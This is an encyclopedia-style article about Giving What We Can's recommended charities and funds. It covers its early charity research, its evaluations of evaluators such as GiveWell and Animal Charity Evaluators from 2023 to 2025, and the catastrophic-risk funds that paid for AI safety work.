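# Giving What We Can's recommended charities and funds

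## What the list is and how it was made before 2023

Giving What We Can is an organisation that encourages people to give more to charity and to choose where to give based on how much good the money does. Two moral philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, founded it in 2009. It is best known for the 10% Pledge, a lifetime commitment to give at least a tenth of one's income to highly effective charities. By April 2026, 12,321 people had taken one of its giving pledges, according to Giving What We Can's *Donation platform* page. It publishes a short list of recommended charities and funds for pledgers and other donors.

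As of December 2026, Giving What We Can's *Best Charities* page lists eight entries, six in global health and two in animal welfare. Four are single charities and four are funds, which pool donations and let specialists decide who gets the money. GiveWell, which researches global health charities, runs two of the funds. EA Funds, a grantmaker from the effective altruism movement, and Animal Charity Evaluators run one each.

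| Entry | What a gift pays for | Unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria Foundation | Bed nets against malaria | $6 for a net that covers two people for two years |
| Malaria Consortium | Medicine that prevents malaria | $7 per child for one malaria season |
| Helen Keller Intl | Vitamin A for children | $2 for a year's supply |
| New Incentives | Incentives for childhood vaccination | $146 for all of one child's routine vaccinations |
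| GiveWell | High-priority funding needs in global health | None |
| GiveWell (wider range) | Global health programmes, including newer or riskier ones that could become top charities | None |
| EA Funds | Work for farmed animals, from corporate advocacy to alternative proteins | $10 for "dozens or hundreds" of animals |
| Animal Charity Evaluators | New and emerging animal advocacy projects around the world | None |

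The unit costs are prices of things delivered, not a ranking of the charities. A full set of vaccinations costs about seventy times as much as a year of vitamin A, but which does more good depends on how many of those children would otherwise have died or fallen ill. Evaluators make that calculation, and the charities are on the list because of it. The animal figure is even less precise, since "protect" could mean anything from a slightly better cage to no cage.

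The list also has a section on global catastrophic risks, meaning dangers that could harm people worldwide, such as uncontrolled AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. That section has an introduction but no outside fund, because the two funds it used to list closed in 2026.

### Recommended programmes, supported programmes and cause area funds

Giving What We Can relies on evaluators rather than assessing charities itself. Evaluators are organisations that find and compare giving opportunities, and they recommend charities, make grants or both. Since 2023, Giving What We Can has assessed evaluators before relying on them. A charity or fund that reaches the list this way is called a recommended programme.

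Donors can also use the platform to give to supported programmes, which Giving What We Can does not recommend. In April 2026 there were 53 of these and ten recommended ones, and the supported programmes extended to climate change and the promotion of effective giving. The bar for supported programmes is much lower. Each must work on a pressing problem and take a reasonably promising approach, which Giving What We Can judges from the programme's stated mission and description. One test in the *2025 Inclusion Criteria* is whether the programme will raise at least $50,000 a year through the platform. *Applications open for new supported programs*, the 2026 call for applicants, describes the wider menu as a service to donors and an acknowledgement that the organisation's recommendations rest on very specific criteria.

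A charity's presence on the platform is only weak evidence that it is among the best, and its absence from the list is only weak evidence that it is not. In *How we choose which charities to recommend*, Giving What We Can acknowledges that highly effective programmes may be missing because it has not yet assessed the evaluator that backs them, or because no evaluator has looked at them.

Giving What We Can runs three cause area funds, one for each part of the list, for donors who would rather not choose. When the funds launched in November 2023, the offer was that a donor would set up a single gift and the research team would allocate the pooled money according to its latest research. If the recommendations changed, the team would change the allocation without the donor having to do anything (*GWWC's new recommendations and cause area funds*, 2023). The health fund now grants to GiveWell,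 and the animal fund splits its money between the two animal funds in the table. A donor could copy either allocation by hand today, so these two cause area funds add only the updating. The list has nothing to copy for catastrophic risk, where Giving What We Can's own Risks and Resilience Fund is the only fund left on the page.

### Why good done per dollar, and not overhead

The evaluators behind the list judge a charity by what its total spending achieves. They count overhead, the share of spending that goes on administration, as one part of the cost. Many people learned to judge charities by overhead, which is easy to find in a charity's accounts. But a charity can keep its overhead very low while running a programme that achieves almost nothing, or spend heavily on good managers and save many lives.

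Charity Navigator, which rates a huge number of charities, used to focus on financial health and the ratio of programme to administrative costs. It has since added an impact score, which Giving What We Can welcomes in its FAQ answer *What's the difference between this list of top-rated charities…*. That score makes up half of the rating where the data exist, but a charity can still earn four stars without an impact score. The bigger objection is that Charity Navigator compares each programme with others of its own type, so a charity can score very well by being good at something that does comparatively little.

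Giving What We Can gives the example of two charities that both scored a perfect 100. The Navy Seal Foundation gives scholarships to military personnel in rich countries, and $3,200 would raise one recipient's income by $7,500. The same sum given to the Against Malaria Foundation would buy about 640 nets and protect 1,280 people for up to four years. The example is a little out of date, since at the list's current figures $3,200 would cover roughly 1,070 people for two years, less than half as much protection. Comparing a scholarship with protection from malaria also requires a value judgement, which no rating can avoid. Still, few donors who saw both results would call them equal, and a rating that compares only similar charities hides the difference.

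### How much money is involved

About 20,000 donors and pledgers record over $80 million in donations a year with the organisation, according to Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation*. The evaluation's main estimate, which is meant to count only the money that Giving What We Can caused to reach highly effective charities, was about $16 million in 2025. The organisation cost its funders $2.3 million that year, so the estimate works out to $7 for each dollar spent, compared with $6 in the previous evaluation.

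These figures measure the whole organisation, not the list. In *Our impact*, Giving What We Can attributes most of the effect to recruiting and supporting pledgers, who don't have to follow the list. The $7 is an average over money already spent, so it is weak evidence of marginal cost-effectiveness, the good done by the next dollar. It also depends on surveys and on models of what people would have given anyway.

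### The early lists, 2013 to 2016

Giving What We Can once did its own charity research. In March 2013, it reported in *Should we fund nutrient fortification for kids in the developing world?* that its health team was investigating Project Healthy Children. This small charity places advisers inside African governments to get vitamins and minerals added to staple foods. Three people at the London School of Economics had done the key work.

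Later that year the charity joined the list, and Giving What We Can split the list in two. The Against Malaria Foundation and the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which helps governments treat children for parasitic worms, became "high-confidence" recommendations. Project Healthy Children and Deworm the World, another deworming programme, became "opportunities for leverage". These two were less closely studied and harder to measure because they work through government policy, but they might do more good per dollar. Giving What We Can's *Project Healthy Children* announcement included a reply from GiveWell, which saw significant unanswered questions about both charities' track records and expected more impact per dollar from its own top three charities. Giving What We Can answered that a charity that might do several times as much good deserved to be taken seriously even without comprehensive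 proof.

GiveWell and Giving What We Can also disagreed about GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor households. GiveWell recommended it, but Giving What We Can did not. *Why we (still) don't recommend GiveDirectly* (2014) compared cash and deworming as investments. Deworming pays off if healthier children earn more as adults, and two studies suggested earnings gains of over 20%. Cash pays off through what families invest, mainly in metal roofs that save them the cost of replacing thatch. GiveWell's 2012 model had assumed that families invest 75% of the money. A randomised trial in Kenya by Johannes Haushofer and Jeremy Shapiro then indicated that they invest about 30%, with a return on roofs of 7 to 14% a year. The trial also found other benefits, including more food and greater well-being, but on these numbers deworming was still the better investment.

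Giving What We Can acknowledged an underlying difference in method. It put more weight on explicit cost-effectiveness estimates, while GiveWell distrusted them and gave more credit to transparency and self-monitoring. Both positions are defensible. The deworming estimate relied on two studies of long-run income, one of them about hookworm eradication in the American South, and any ranking of charities based on such an estimate is subject to all of its uncertainty.

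Giving What We Can confirmed its four recommended charities on 5 December 2014, in *Our recommended charities for the year* (2014), and again on 16 December 2015, when it classed two as "top" and two as "promising". By then some donors worried about fungibility, the degree to which a gift replaces money that another funder would have given anyway. Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on GiveWell's recommendation, was about to give $22.8 million to the Against Malaria Foundation and $10.8 million to Deworm the World. Giving What We Can (2015) replied that a foundation with the same aims would spend any money it saved on other effective charities. That is reasonable as long as the foundation's next-best option is nearly as good. Deworm the World was a harder case, because GiveWell estimated that it had no short-term funding gap left. Giving What We Can kept it on the list to avoid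 disrupting its work, and said it might reconsider the next year.

It soon stopped making such decisions. The charity research that began inside Giving What We Can had by then moved to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which announced the end of the project in *CEA update, February 2017* (2017). One reason was that the research added too little, because the team's expertise overlapped too much with that of GiveWell and the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker. One of the team's researchers went to work for GiveWell. According to a notice on old reports such as *Project Healthy Children* (2015), the reports reflect the organisation's thinking as of late 2016, and it now relies on others.

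### Five trusted evaluators

Giving What We Can's *Announcing GWWC's new giving recommendations*, published on 24 November 2022, covered 12 top-rated funds and 14 top-rated charities, with up to ten more to follow. The recommendations came from five "trusted evaluators": GiveWell, Animal Charity Evaluators, Founders Pledge, EA Funds and Longview Philanthropy. The four charities on the 2015 list had all worked on health in poor countries. The new list added animal welfare and "creating a better future", and it put funds first. Giving What We Can compared the funds to investment funds, which save people from picking stocks themselves.

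Before 2023, Giving What We Can had little basis for trusting the five evaluators. It later explained that it had chosen evaluators using "rough heuristics", such as their public reputation among effective-giving organisations and whether their stated approach seemed to fit its donors' goals. *Why did you decide to more deeply investigate the third-party evaluators you use?* defends the old choices on the ground that the evaluators shared Giving What We Can's belief in impact, cost-effectiveness and careful reasoning. But an evaluator can hold those beliefs and still be poor at finding good charities.

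In *GWWC Should Require Public Charity Evaluations* (January 2023), Jeff Kaufman, a donor whose wife had been president of Giving What We Can, pointed out that StrongMinds, which treats depression in poor countries, was "top rated" because of a Founders Pledge review from March 2019 that nobody had publicly updated. For another charity, Suvita, the linked justification was one paragraph about a $50,000 grant. Giving What We Can responded that it meant to point donors to the best places to give, which need not be the best documented ones. That is a fair answer for donors who already trust the evaluator, but Kaufman argued that people who pick single charities over funds often do so because they don't want to rely on private judgements.

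A second post, *GWWC's handling of conflicting funding bars*, revealed a rule that donors could not see. GiveWell wanted a charity to be about ten times as cost-effective as giving cash to the very poor, whereas Founders Pledge accepted anything at least as good as cash. Giving What We Can had set its threshold at about three times cash and applied it using Founders Pledge's unpublished estimates. The Schistosomiasis Control Initiative had no badge, even though GiveWell estimated that it was roughly 13 times as cost-effective as cash. GiveWell had dropped deworming from its top charities in 2022 because it was too uncertain, but wrote in *Changes to our top charity criteria and a new giving option* that its view of the programmes themselves had not changed. Later in 2023, Giving What We Can restored the top rating to three deworming charities, based on Founders Pledge research that was not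 public at the time.

On the same day as the 2022 list, the research team published *Evaluating the evaluators* (Hoeijmakers and Townsend, 2022), which argued that donors and fundraisers had "very little to go on" in choosing between evaluators. It counted over 40 organisations in effective giving. More than 25 of these only raised money and relied mainly on GiveWell, Animal Charity Evaluators and Founders Pledge for research, so misplaced trust in any of the three would affect donors well beyond Giving What We Can's website. From 2023 the team, then two people, would examine evaluators' methods and promote the recommendations of those that met a certain standard.

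One reader, Hendrik Broering, asked who would then evaluate Giving What We Can, and whether it would be "turtles all the way down". Hoeijmakers replied in the comments on *Evaluating the evaluators* that the same objection applies to the first evaluators, since charities already report on themselves, and that each extra layer of evaluation should be judged by what it adds. Hoeijmakers thought a second layer was now worth adding but a third was not, because the second would contain at most one organisation to check.

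## How evaluators are judged, and the choices in global health and animal welfare, 2023 to 2025

The research team could not examine every evaluator in 2023, so it surveyed 16 fundraising organisations about which evaluations would help them most, and it favoured evaluators that its own donors already used or that had shaped the 2022 list. It chose two in each of three cause areas because it wanted to compare evaluators where possible but preferred a few careful evaluations to many thin ones. Giving What We Can acknowledges that these choices affected the recommendations. The team did not evaluate Founders Pledge, one of the five evaluators behind the 2022 list, so charities that were on the list only because of Founders Pledge's research came off it.

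### From first questions to a decision

Each evaluation begins with a general list of questions, which the researchers turn into a request for documents. They read the documents and choose a few cruxes, the points that will determine their decision. For EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund, one crux was whether how it reviewed and graded applications followed marginal cost-effectiveness. For the Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by their effect on people's wellbeing, the cruxes were narrower research questions. The evaluator comments on the cruxes, and the researchers sometimes change them in response. The researchers then investigate, share their thinking with the evaluator as they go, and stop when they believe they can justify a decision. Whitfield (2024), in *Evaluating Evaluators 2024*, describes a further step in which outside experts comment on the cruxes before the investigation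 and on the draft conclusions after it.

The cruxes differ from one evaluator to the next, so the reports have no common scorecard that readers could use to compare how well the evaluators did.

The team now applies a weaker test than the one it started with. It first asked whether an evaluator "reliably recommended and/or granted to the most cost-effective funding opportunities". Outside reviewers objected that, taken literally, no evaluator could claim to do that. Giving What We Can explained that it had meant only that none of the other options it had evaluated looked clearly better in advance, and it rewrote the test to say so.

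This makes the standard depend on the competition. A new evaluator has to look at least comparable to any the team already relies on in that field, but if there is none, it only has to be plausibly among the best options that donors can easily reach. One of the researchers accepted that the only evaluator in a field might pass even if the team was not particularly impressed by its work. A recommendation therefore means that the team looked at a handful of organisations and found none that was clearly better.

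In 2023 and 2024, Giving What We Can's team spent about 10 researcher-days on each evaluator, much of it on planning, correspondence and discussion. That left time to read only a few grants or calculations closely, so several of the decisions below depend on spot checks of about three. The researchers had little expertise in the subjects, many evaluators had never prepared for outside scrutiny, and the team did not always see all the relevant information. It also had conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy, for instance, had funded both Giving What We Can and Animal Charity Evaluators.

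The team takes a worldview as given, such as a preference for helping people over animals, and looks for the best option within it. It does not rank the three cause areas against each other. When a reader asked what it would tell someone with $1 million and no preference, Giving What We Can suggested an equal split between its three cause area funds. It could not confidently rule out that the Animal Welfare Fund was at least ten times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. It also had not considered whether saving human lives might harm animals, since the people saved go on to eat meat. The team stayed neutral because it thought two researchers should not impose their own values on donors. It still had to decide which worldviews were plausible enough to serve, and it admitted that it had no strong justification for where it set that threshold.

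The table gives the decisions in global health and animal welfare. In 2023 the team also recommended two funds for catastrophic risks.

| Year | Evaluator or programme | Decision | Effect on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GiveWell | Rely on it | Its funds and top charities stayed |
| 2023 | Happier Lives Institute | Evaluation not finished | None |
| 2023 | EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund | Recommend it | Listed, with half of the animal cause area fund |
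| 2023 | Animal Charity Evaluators | Rely on neither its charity list nor its Movement Grants | The Humane League's corporate campaigns listed as an exception, with the other half |
| 2024 | Founders Pledge's Global Health and Development Fund | Do not rely on it | None |
| 2024 | Animal Charity Evaluators' Movement Grants | Recommend it | Added, and took over The Humane League's half |
| 2024 | Animal Charity Evaluators' charity list | Do not rely on it | None |
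| 2025 | GiveWell | Keep relying on it | None |
| 2025 | Happier Lives Institute | Do not rely on it yet | None |

### Global health: GiveWell and its challengers

Giving What We Can's researchers examined GiveWell's cost-effectiveness analyses in *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) and never had the impression that GiveWell was exaggerating. The mistakes they found in its reasoning were mostly minor, though GiveWell often explained that reasoning poorly. They were struck by how much the analyses depended on subjective judgement. GiveWell has to decide how much improving a life counts against saving one, and several key inputs in its deworming estimates are also judgement calls. The researchers thought that reasonable people could reach different conclusions but that GiveWell had justified its own well enough.

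In 2025 the team checked again, this time spending about 20 researcher-days on each evaluator. It examined GiveWell's analysis of Helen Keller Intl's vitamin A programme and two of GiveWell's grant evaluations, one for malnutrition treatment by the charity Taimaka. Giving What We Can's *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025) reports that GiveWell checked inputs carefully and had made progress on all three weaknesses from 2023, in transparency, the review of past forecasts and the handling of uncertainty. The team still asked for clearer write-ups of grants and better reasons for subjective inputs. Three analyses are a small sample of GiveWell's work, but the team only wanted to know whether standards had slipped since 2023 and whether it had missed anything serious.

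Relying on GiveWell alone has made several funds nearly interchangeable. A commenter on the 2023 results pointed out that GiveWell advised four of them: its own Top Charities Fund and All Grants Fund, EA Funds' Global Health and Development Fund, and Giving What We Can's new health fund. Giving What We Can agreed the overlap was substantial and said that, for the time being, a gift to its own fund would have the same effect as a gift to the All Grants Fund. Since 2024 it has planned to pass the whole health fund on to the All Grants Fund, so donors don't diversify by splitting a gift between the two.

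In *Our 2024 evaluations of evaluators* (2024), Giving What We Can's team considered whether Founders Pledge's fund matched GiveWell. The fund aims to back only work that is at least ten times as cost-effective as giving cash. The team checked the rough calculations behind three grants and found errors and poorly justified inputs that could mean the true figure was below ten. The senior researcher who ran the fund had also just left, and the team thought too few people were checking the work. It concluded that the fund might well match GiveWell, but that it couldn't justify saying so.

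Founders Pledge's research director thought the comparison unfair. In a discussion to which Animal Charity Evaluators (2024) also contributed, the director doubted that any organisation except GiveWell could pass, because GiveWell had become the standard for methods and certainty as well as for results. The fund makes many grants of $50,000 to $200,000, often to young organisations that need money quickly. Making each estimate as precise as GiveWell's would take time away from finding the next promising organisation. The fund's former manager, by then at GiveWell, added that none of its grants yet looked like a failure, though many were too recent to judge, and asked why three early calculations should count for more than what happened after the grants.

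Giving What We Can answered that it did not require GiveWell's precision. Founders Pledge made a grant only when its calculation came out above ten, so it was fair to ask whether the calculations could be trusted. Another commenter showed why even random errors matter here. Suppose 100 possible grants are all worth about 10, and a hasty evaluator's estimates are off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3. If the evaluator funds the 16 with the highest estimates, all of them will appear to be worth about 13 or more. The errors don't cancel out, because the evaluator funds the grants it has overestimated. The research director accepted that this happens, other things being equal. A systematic count of how past grants turned out would address this problem better than the recollection of the person who made them, and it might well favour the fund.

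The Happier Lives Institute came closest to joining GiveWell as an evaluator that Giving What We Can relies on. Giving What We Can stopped its 2023 evaluation of the institute because finishing didn't seem worth the effort. In 2025 it completed one and called the result "an unusually difficult decision". The institute serves donors who care more about improving lives than about saving them, and its top charities treat depression. When Giving What We Can put the institute's 2024 assumptions for Taimaka into the institute's own 2022 model of the Against Malaria Foundation, the foundation's estimate rose to roughly the level of the institute's top picks. Giving What We Can also worried about Friendship Bench, a therapy charity that the institute recommends, because attendance was low and the charity's own monitoring indicated much smaller effects than the pooled studies of therapy.

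In its reply to Giving What We Can (2025), the institute agreed that its assumptions were inconsistent and promised to revisit them. But it thought it too early to conclude that bed nets greatly improve lives. Much of the case for that conclusion depends on small, lasting gains in income, and the institute did not know whether a 1% rise for 40 years does as much for wellbeing as a 40% rise for one year, whereas its therapy charities have direct data on how people feel. That is a good reason to treat the recalculated figure with caution, and Giving What We Can called it highly uncertain. Still, the recalculation shows that the institute's ranking could change when its own assumptions are applied consistently, which is a problem for anyone who has to rely on it.

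The institute also remarked that direct comparison with GiveWell is a high standard. No other evaluator has met it so far. The evaluations cannot show whether this is because the test favours whichever evaluator passed first or because GiveWell, with about 39 researchers, is better at this work than much smaller teams.

### The Humane League as a worked example

Animal welfare had no equivalent of GiveWell. In 2023 the team was satisfied with the Animal Welfare Fund's recent grants, expected it to find more of similar quality, and knew of no clearly better option. It still saw significant room for improvement in some of the fund's reasoning about grants and in the fund's non-financial support for grantees. The team judged Animal Charity Evaluators' Movement Grants, which support small and new advocacy projects, slightly weaker than the Animal Welfare Fund. It also declined to rely on the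 evaluator's list of eleven charities because the process behind the list did not measure marginal cost-effectiveness well enough. One problem was that Animal Charity Evaluators scored some factors from 1 to 7, although, as one commenter pointed out, the benefit to each animal can vary by much more than a factor of seven.

That left a single animal fund, and the team wanted to offer donors a competitive alternative. It asked Animal Charity Evaluators for more material on three of its charities, those for which the evaluator thought it could make the strongest case. None of the three cases was enough by itself. But other people had also studied the work of one of the three, The Humane League, which campaigns for companies to commit to better conditions for chickens. The team recommended these corporate campaigns on four pieces of evidence:

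- Animal Charity Evaluators recommended the charity. Animal Charity Evaluators' *The Humane League* (2023) rated its recent work as highly cost-effective.
- Founders Pledge had estimated the cost-effectiveness of its campaigns in 2018.
- Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had reviewed corporate campaigns for chickens in general in 2019.
- The farm animal team at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, said that the charity could use much more money without strongly diminishing returns.

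All four have weaknesses, most of which Giving What We Can listed itself. It had just decided not to rely on Animal Charity Evaluators, and it had never evaluated the other three organisations. The two older reports covered campaigns of 2016 and 2017, mainly in the United States and Europe, when the easiest victories were still available. The team expected the current campaigns to be "(much) less cost-effective" than those. It had asked Open Philanthropy whether the charity was a cost-effective choice, not whether it was the best one. Together, the four are decent evidence that the campaigns were a good use of money, but little evidence on whether the other ten charities were better.

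Critics pressed that point in the comments on the 2023 results. One, James, noted that eight of the eleven charities never had a chance, including every charity that Animal Charity Evaluators had last reviewed in 2022, such as the Good Food Institute and the Fish Welfare Initiative. James doubted that many experienced advocates would pick The Humane League as the best place for the next dollar, and suspected measurability bias, a preference for work whose results are easy to measure. James also asked why the Animal Welfare Fund should not manage all the money, since it could make a grant to The Humane League itself if that was the best use.

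Giving What We Can admitted to "some implicit measurability bias" but thought it worth accepting. It had no capacity to evaluate individual charities, so it could either recommend the Animal Welfare Fund alone or add the one charity for which enough evidence already existed. It saw no justifiable difference between the two. Some donors put little trust in grantmakers' private judgement and would reasonably prefer a charity with public evidence behind it. The team also said it had looked for the highest expected impact, not certainty.

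The defence explains why the list had one animal charity and not several, but it is less convincing on expected impact. A team that can only estimate the impact of well-documented charities will leave out the others, however ambitious it is, and Giving What We Can accepted that those others might be better or much worse.

Another commenter raised the issue of fungibility. Open Philanthropy had given The Humane League $8.3 million in 2023, so other donors' gifts might only save Open Philanthropy money, most of which it would spend on causes other than animals. After Lewis Bollard, who ran Open Philanthropy's farm animal programme, shared some thoughts, the commenter concluded that donors need not worry much about this.

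Animal Charity Evaluators thanked the team for the scrutiny but rejected the implication that The Humane League was better than the other ten charities it recommended. It would have liked to submit material on more than three charities and to have had more time, since the deadlines fell while it was finishing its own recommendations. It also thought that Giving What We Can underestimated how hard it is to calculate marginal cost-effectiveness for animal charities. It had built rough models of this kind in earlier years and abandoned them. More fundamentally, it wanted to support many ways of helping animals, because it believed that nobody knows which work best and that different approaches reinforce each other. It worried that concentrating money on the most convincing short-term case could leave too little for work that turns out to be pivotal.

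### Movement Grants replaces The Humane League

The exception lasted one year. By 2024 Animal Charity Evaluators had changed Movement Grants in ways that addressed most of the team's complaints. It dropped its limits of $50,000 per grant and $150,000 in lifetime funding per organisation. In 2023 it had funded about 25% of applicants but gave only about a tenth of those the full amount they needed. In 2024 it funded about 10% of applicants and gave 70% of those the full amount. It awarded $1,024,172 to 30 projects that year, according to its *2024 ACE Year In Review* (2024).

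The team had also thought that Movement Grants gave too much weight to places with little animal advocacy and too little to the quality of the projects. Whitfield found that a country's neglectedness counted for about 3% of the total in the scoring model (13% of a component worth about a quarter). Sub-Saharan Africa's share of the money had fallen from 33% to 8%. Whitfield treated these figures as modest evidence and put more weight on the reasoning behind three grants, in Thailand, Hungary and Ghana. All three had a clear plan and a fairly convincing way to grow. Whitfield concluded that there was no longer a justifiable difference between Movement Grants and the Animal Welfare Fund. But the team did not re-examine the Animal Welfare Fund that year, so Whitfield was comparing Movement Grants in 2024 with the Animal Welfare Fund in 2023.

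The charity list failed again. The team saw improvements but was not convinced that Animal Charity Evaluators chose charities by how many animals they helped or by what they would do with additional money. Animal Charity Evaluators suspected that its detailed public reviews had counted against it, since the team seemed to judge what it published more than how it decided. It also doubted that any evaluator of whole animal charities could compete, on this test, with a fund that pays for single projects. Founders Pledge made much the same complaint about GiveWell. The complaint has some force, because a fund can pay for only a charity's best project, whereas an evaluator that recommends the charity is responsible for whatever it does with the money.

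Once it had two funds to recommend, the team removed The Humane League from its list. It stressed that it had not lowered its opinion of the charity, which stayed on the platform as a supported programme. Giving What We Can (2024) explained that the evidence was out of date and that a charity's work changes faster than a grantmaker's methods. Yet the two older reports were already more than four years old when the team relied on them in 2023. The bigger change was that the list no longer needed a second animal option, and the team acknowledged that this made another exception harder to justify. Animal Charity Evaluators reviewed The Humane League again a year later and renewed its own recommendation in *Announcing our 2025 Charity Recommendations* (2025).

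The 2025 round covered only global health. Whitfield had planned to re-evaluate the Animal Welfare Fund that year, and at the end of 2025 Giving What We Can still listed this among its next priorities. It does not appear to have published a 2026 round in either area. Giving What We Can's *Animal Charity Evaluators* still recommended Movement Grants in August 2026, based on the 2024 evaluation. The recommendations of both animal funds therefore depend on the team's 2023 assessment of the Animal Welfare Fund, directly for that fund and by comparison for Movement Grants.

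## The two funds that carried AI safety, 2022 to mid-2026

Giving What We Can had the least evidence in its third area, global catastrophic risks. In 2023 its research team recommended two funds in that area, EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund and a fund run by Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors free of charge. They were the only outside funds on the list that spent heavily on AI safety.

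### What each fund paid for

The Long-Term Future Fund made many small grants, often to individuals and mostly for work on AI risk. From 2021 it accepted applications from anyone at any time, for almost any project that might improve the long-term future. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) lists, among other grants, $18,000 for the first part of an Oxford doctorate on modelling viral pandemics and $6,917 for two researchers to apply the lessons of COVID-19 to other catastrophes. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, abergal (2023), who chaired the fund from 2021 to 2023, described several grants as "great", including support for Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, and for SERI MATS, which trains AI safety researchers.

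Longview's fund made fewer and larger grants. Giving What We Can started it in 2022 as the Longtermism Fund because it saw a need for a fund that backed bigger projects donors could easily understand (Townsend, *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, 2023). Longview chose the grants, and in November 2023 it took over the whole fund and renamed it the Emerging Challenges Fund. The fund covered AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons. In addition to applying Longview's usual criteria, it preferred projects that a range of donors could see the case for and that would benefit from having many funders instead of one.

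Longview Philanthropy listed these grants for 2024:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Six EU civil society organisations | $733,000 | Emergency support for work on the EU AI Act |
| Council on Strategic Risks | $210,000 | Promoting non-nuclear deterrence |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | $150,000 | Placing technical experts in government |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $150,000 | Advice on biosecurity and AI policy |
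| Pacific Forum | $50,000 | Unofficial talks between the US and China |

The six European groups had been invited to help draft the AI Act's Code of Practice, which spells out how companies that make general-purpose AI models can comply with the law. Longview gave them over half of the year's money and called the grants a model for the fund. The groups needed the money urgently, and they would look more independent with many small donors than with a single large donor. The 2023 grants were smaller and went more to research. The largest was $220,000 to Model Evaluation and Threat Research, which tests what AI systems can do.

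In 2025, the fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors and made six grants, according to Longview Philanthropy. Longview directed over $50 million in total that year, so the public fund was a small part of its work.

### What the 2023 evaluations found

Longview gave the team partial information on every grant the fund had made. The team could read nearly the whole case for several grants, but for the others it saw only what Longview had told donors, which usually left out some considerations. The team also read some or all of the reasoning behind six past grants or investigations from Longview's wider work, along with Longview's internal process document, its grantee questionnaires and an annotated list of its advisers.

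Townsend was surprised by how large Longview's network was and how actively Longview used it to find projects. Longview's written cases usually explained how a grant was meant to work, what could go wrong and why Longview thought the arguments for it outweighed those against. For one technical grant, Longview had consulted two well-qualified independent advisers and the project's previous funder, and had made some of the money conditional on first-year results. The team looked for a serious gap in the reasoning and didn't find one, but it had no experience in that technical area and had to trust Longview and its advisers on most of the key premises.

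The team could check more of an older grant, made outside the fund, because it knew the recipient. Longview had made forecasts about this organisation, and public information showed that it had done as well as forecast or better. This was the only grant in the evaluation for which the team compared Longview's predictions with results.

Other investigations were less thorough, and at least one barely discussed how large the grant should be. Forecasts were optional, and Longview checked them only when it renewed a grant. The team saw only one project that Longview had considered thoroughly but did not fund, so it learned little about how Longview turned projects down.

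Longview also had no common measure of how much good a grant would do and no fixed bar that a grant had to clear. It ranked its options informally and funded those it ranked highest. Longview argued that maintaining a bar would take time away from finding and assessing grants, and that it made few enough grants to compare them directly. Townsend was persuaded that this might be the right choice. The approach may well suit Longview's staff, but it gives outsiders no standard for checking its grants.

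The Long-Term Future Fund had a scoring system and a bar for funding, but it had trouble keeping up with applications. Giving What We Can praised the quality of its applicants and its basic process for choosing among them. It also thought the fund could use much more money, which made further donations more likely to be cost-effective. Its main criticisms were that the fund recorded too little of its reasoning and was slow to answer applicants. The team attributed both problems to a sharp rise in applications.

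abergal's figures show how sharp the rise was:

| | 2020 | March 2022 to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 211 | 878 |
| Grants | 34 | 263 |
| Total granted | About $1.3 million | About $9.1 million |

Applications roughly quadrupled, while the number of grants rose nearly eightfold. The managers generally worked on the fund for three to ten hours a week alongside their main jobs, and EA Funds had one full-time employee. By 2023 a single manager assessed most applications, and the chair gave a second opinion. The median response time was 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, but a few applicants waited much longer. Things got worse after the collapse in late 2022 of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had funded similar work, because more people applied and less money was available from elsewhere.

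The fund accepted 16% of applications in 2020 and 30% in the later period. Better applicants, a bigger budget or less scrutiny could explain the increase. abergal saw no particular reason to think the quality of grants had declined. To judge, an outsider would need the recorded reasoning, which the team found lacking.

Rebecca Kagan, a former manager of the fund, described another problem caused by the time pressure in a comment on abergal's post. Managers relied on personal networks and on other people's impressions of applicants, so people they already knew were much more likely to get money. New organisations with large budgets took longer to assess, and the fund tended to back individuals instead. If Kagan is right, the fund could have had excellent applicants and still missed many of the best ones from outside its managers' networks.

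The evidence that the fund could use more money was stronger. In *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, Lawrence Chan, who had assessed a batch of AI safety applications for the fund, wanted to support between a third and a half of them. The fund was on course to support far fewer at its level of funding at the time, and he thought it could use another $2 million to $3 million. This was an insider's view in an appeal for donations, but it fits the surge in applications.

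### Why the team split its money equally

Giving What We Can's own Risks and Resilience Fund gave half of its money to each fund. Its team could not find a justifiable difference in how much good each would do with an extra dollar. Experts often disagree about whether a grant does good or harm. Much of the work is new, and it is hard to observe whether it has made a catastrophe less likely. Townsend thought Longview's processes needed less improvement than the Long-Term Future Fund's, but did not infer that Longview's grants were better. Townsend had earlier guessed that some of the Long-Term Future Fund's small grants might be more cost-effective than Longview's typical grant, but dropped that view after studying both funds.

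Each fund could already grant millions of dollars a year, so the team didn't expect its money to make either fund run out of good grants to make. The equal split was a reasonable default because the team couldn't rank the two funds, but it isn't evidence that they were equally good.

One of the clearest differences between the two funds was fungibility. Suppose a think tank needs $150,000 and a large foundation would pay all of it. If Longview's fund gives $50,000, the foundation pays only $100,000 and spends the other $50,000 on its next-best project. The think tank gets $150,000 either way, so the fund's donors have in effect paid for the foundation's next-best project. If that project does 80% as much good per dollar as the think tank, their gift does 80% as much good as it appears to.

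If the Long-Term Future Fund gives $50,000 to a researcher whom nobody else would support, its donors get the full effect of that grant. But if the research does only 60% as much good per dollar as the think tank, they would have done better with the first fund, even though their money there would have replaced someone else's. If the research does 90% as much good, the Long-Term Future Fund was the better choice. A donor therefore needs to know both whether a gift replaces another funder's money and what that funder would do with the money it saves.

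Longview's fund was more likely than the Long-Term Future Fund to replace money from Open Philanthropy or the wealthy donors Longview advises, rather than pay for projects that would otherwise go unfunded. Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy* page repeated the 2015 reassurance that the money saved would go to similar work, but warned that donors with different values might disagree. For example, a donor who cares only about AI might not want to free up money for biosecurity.

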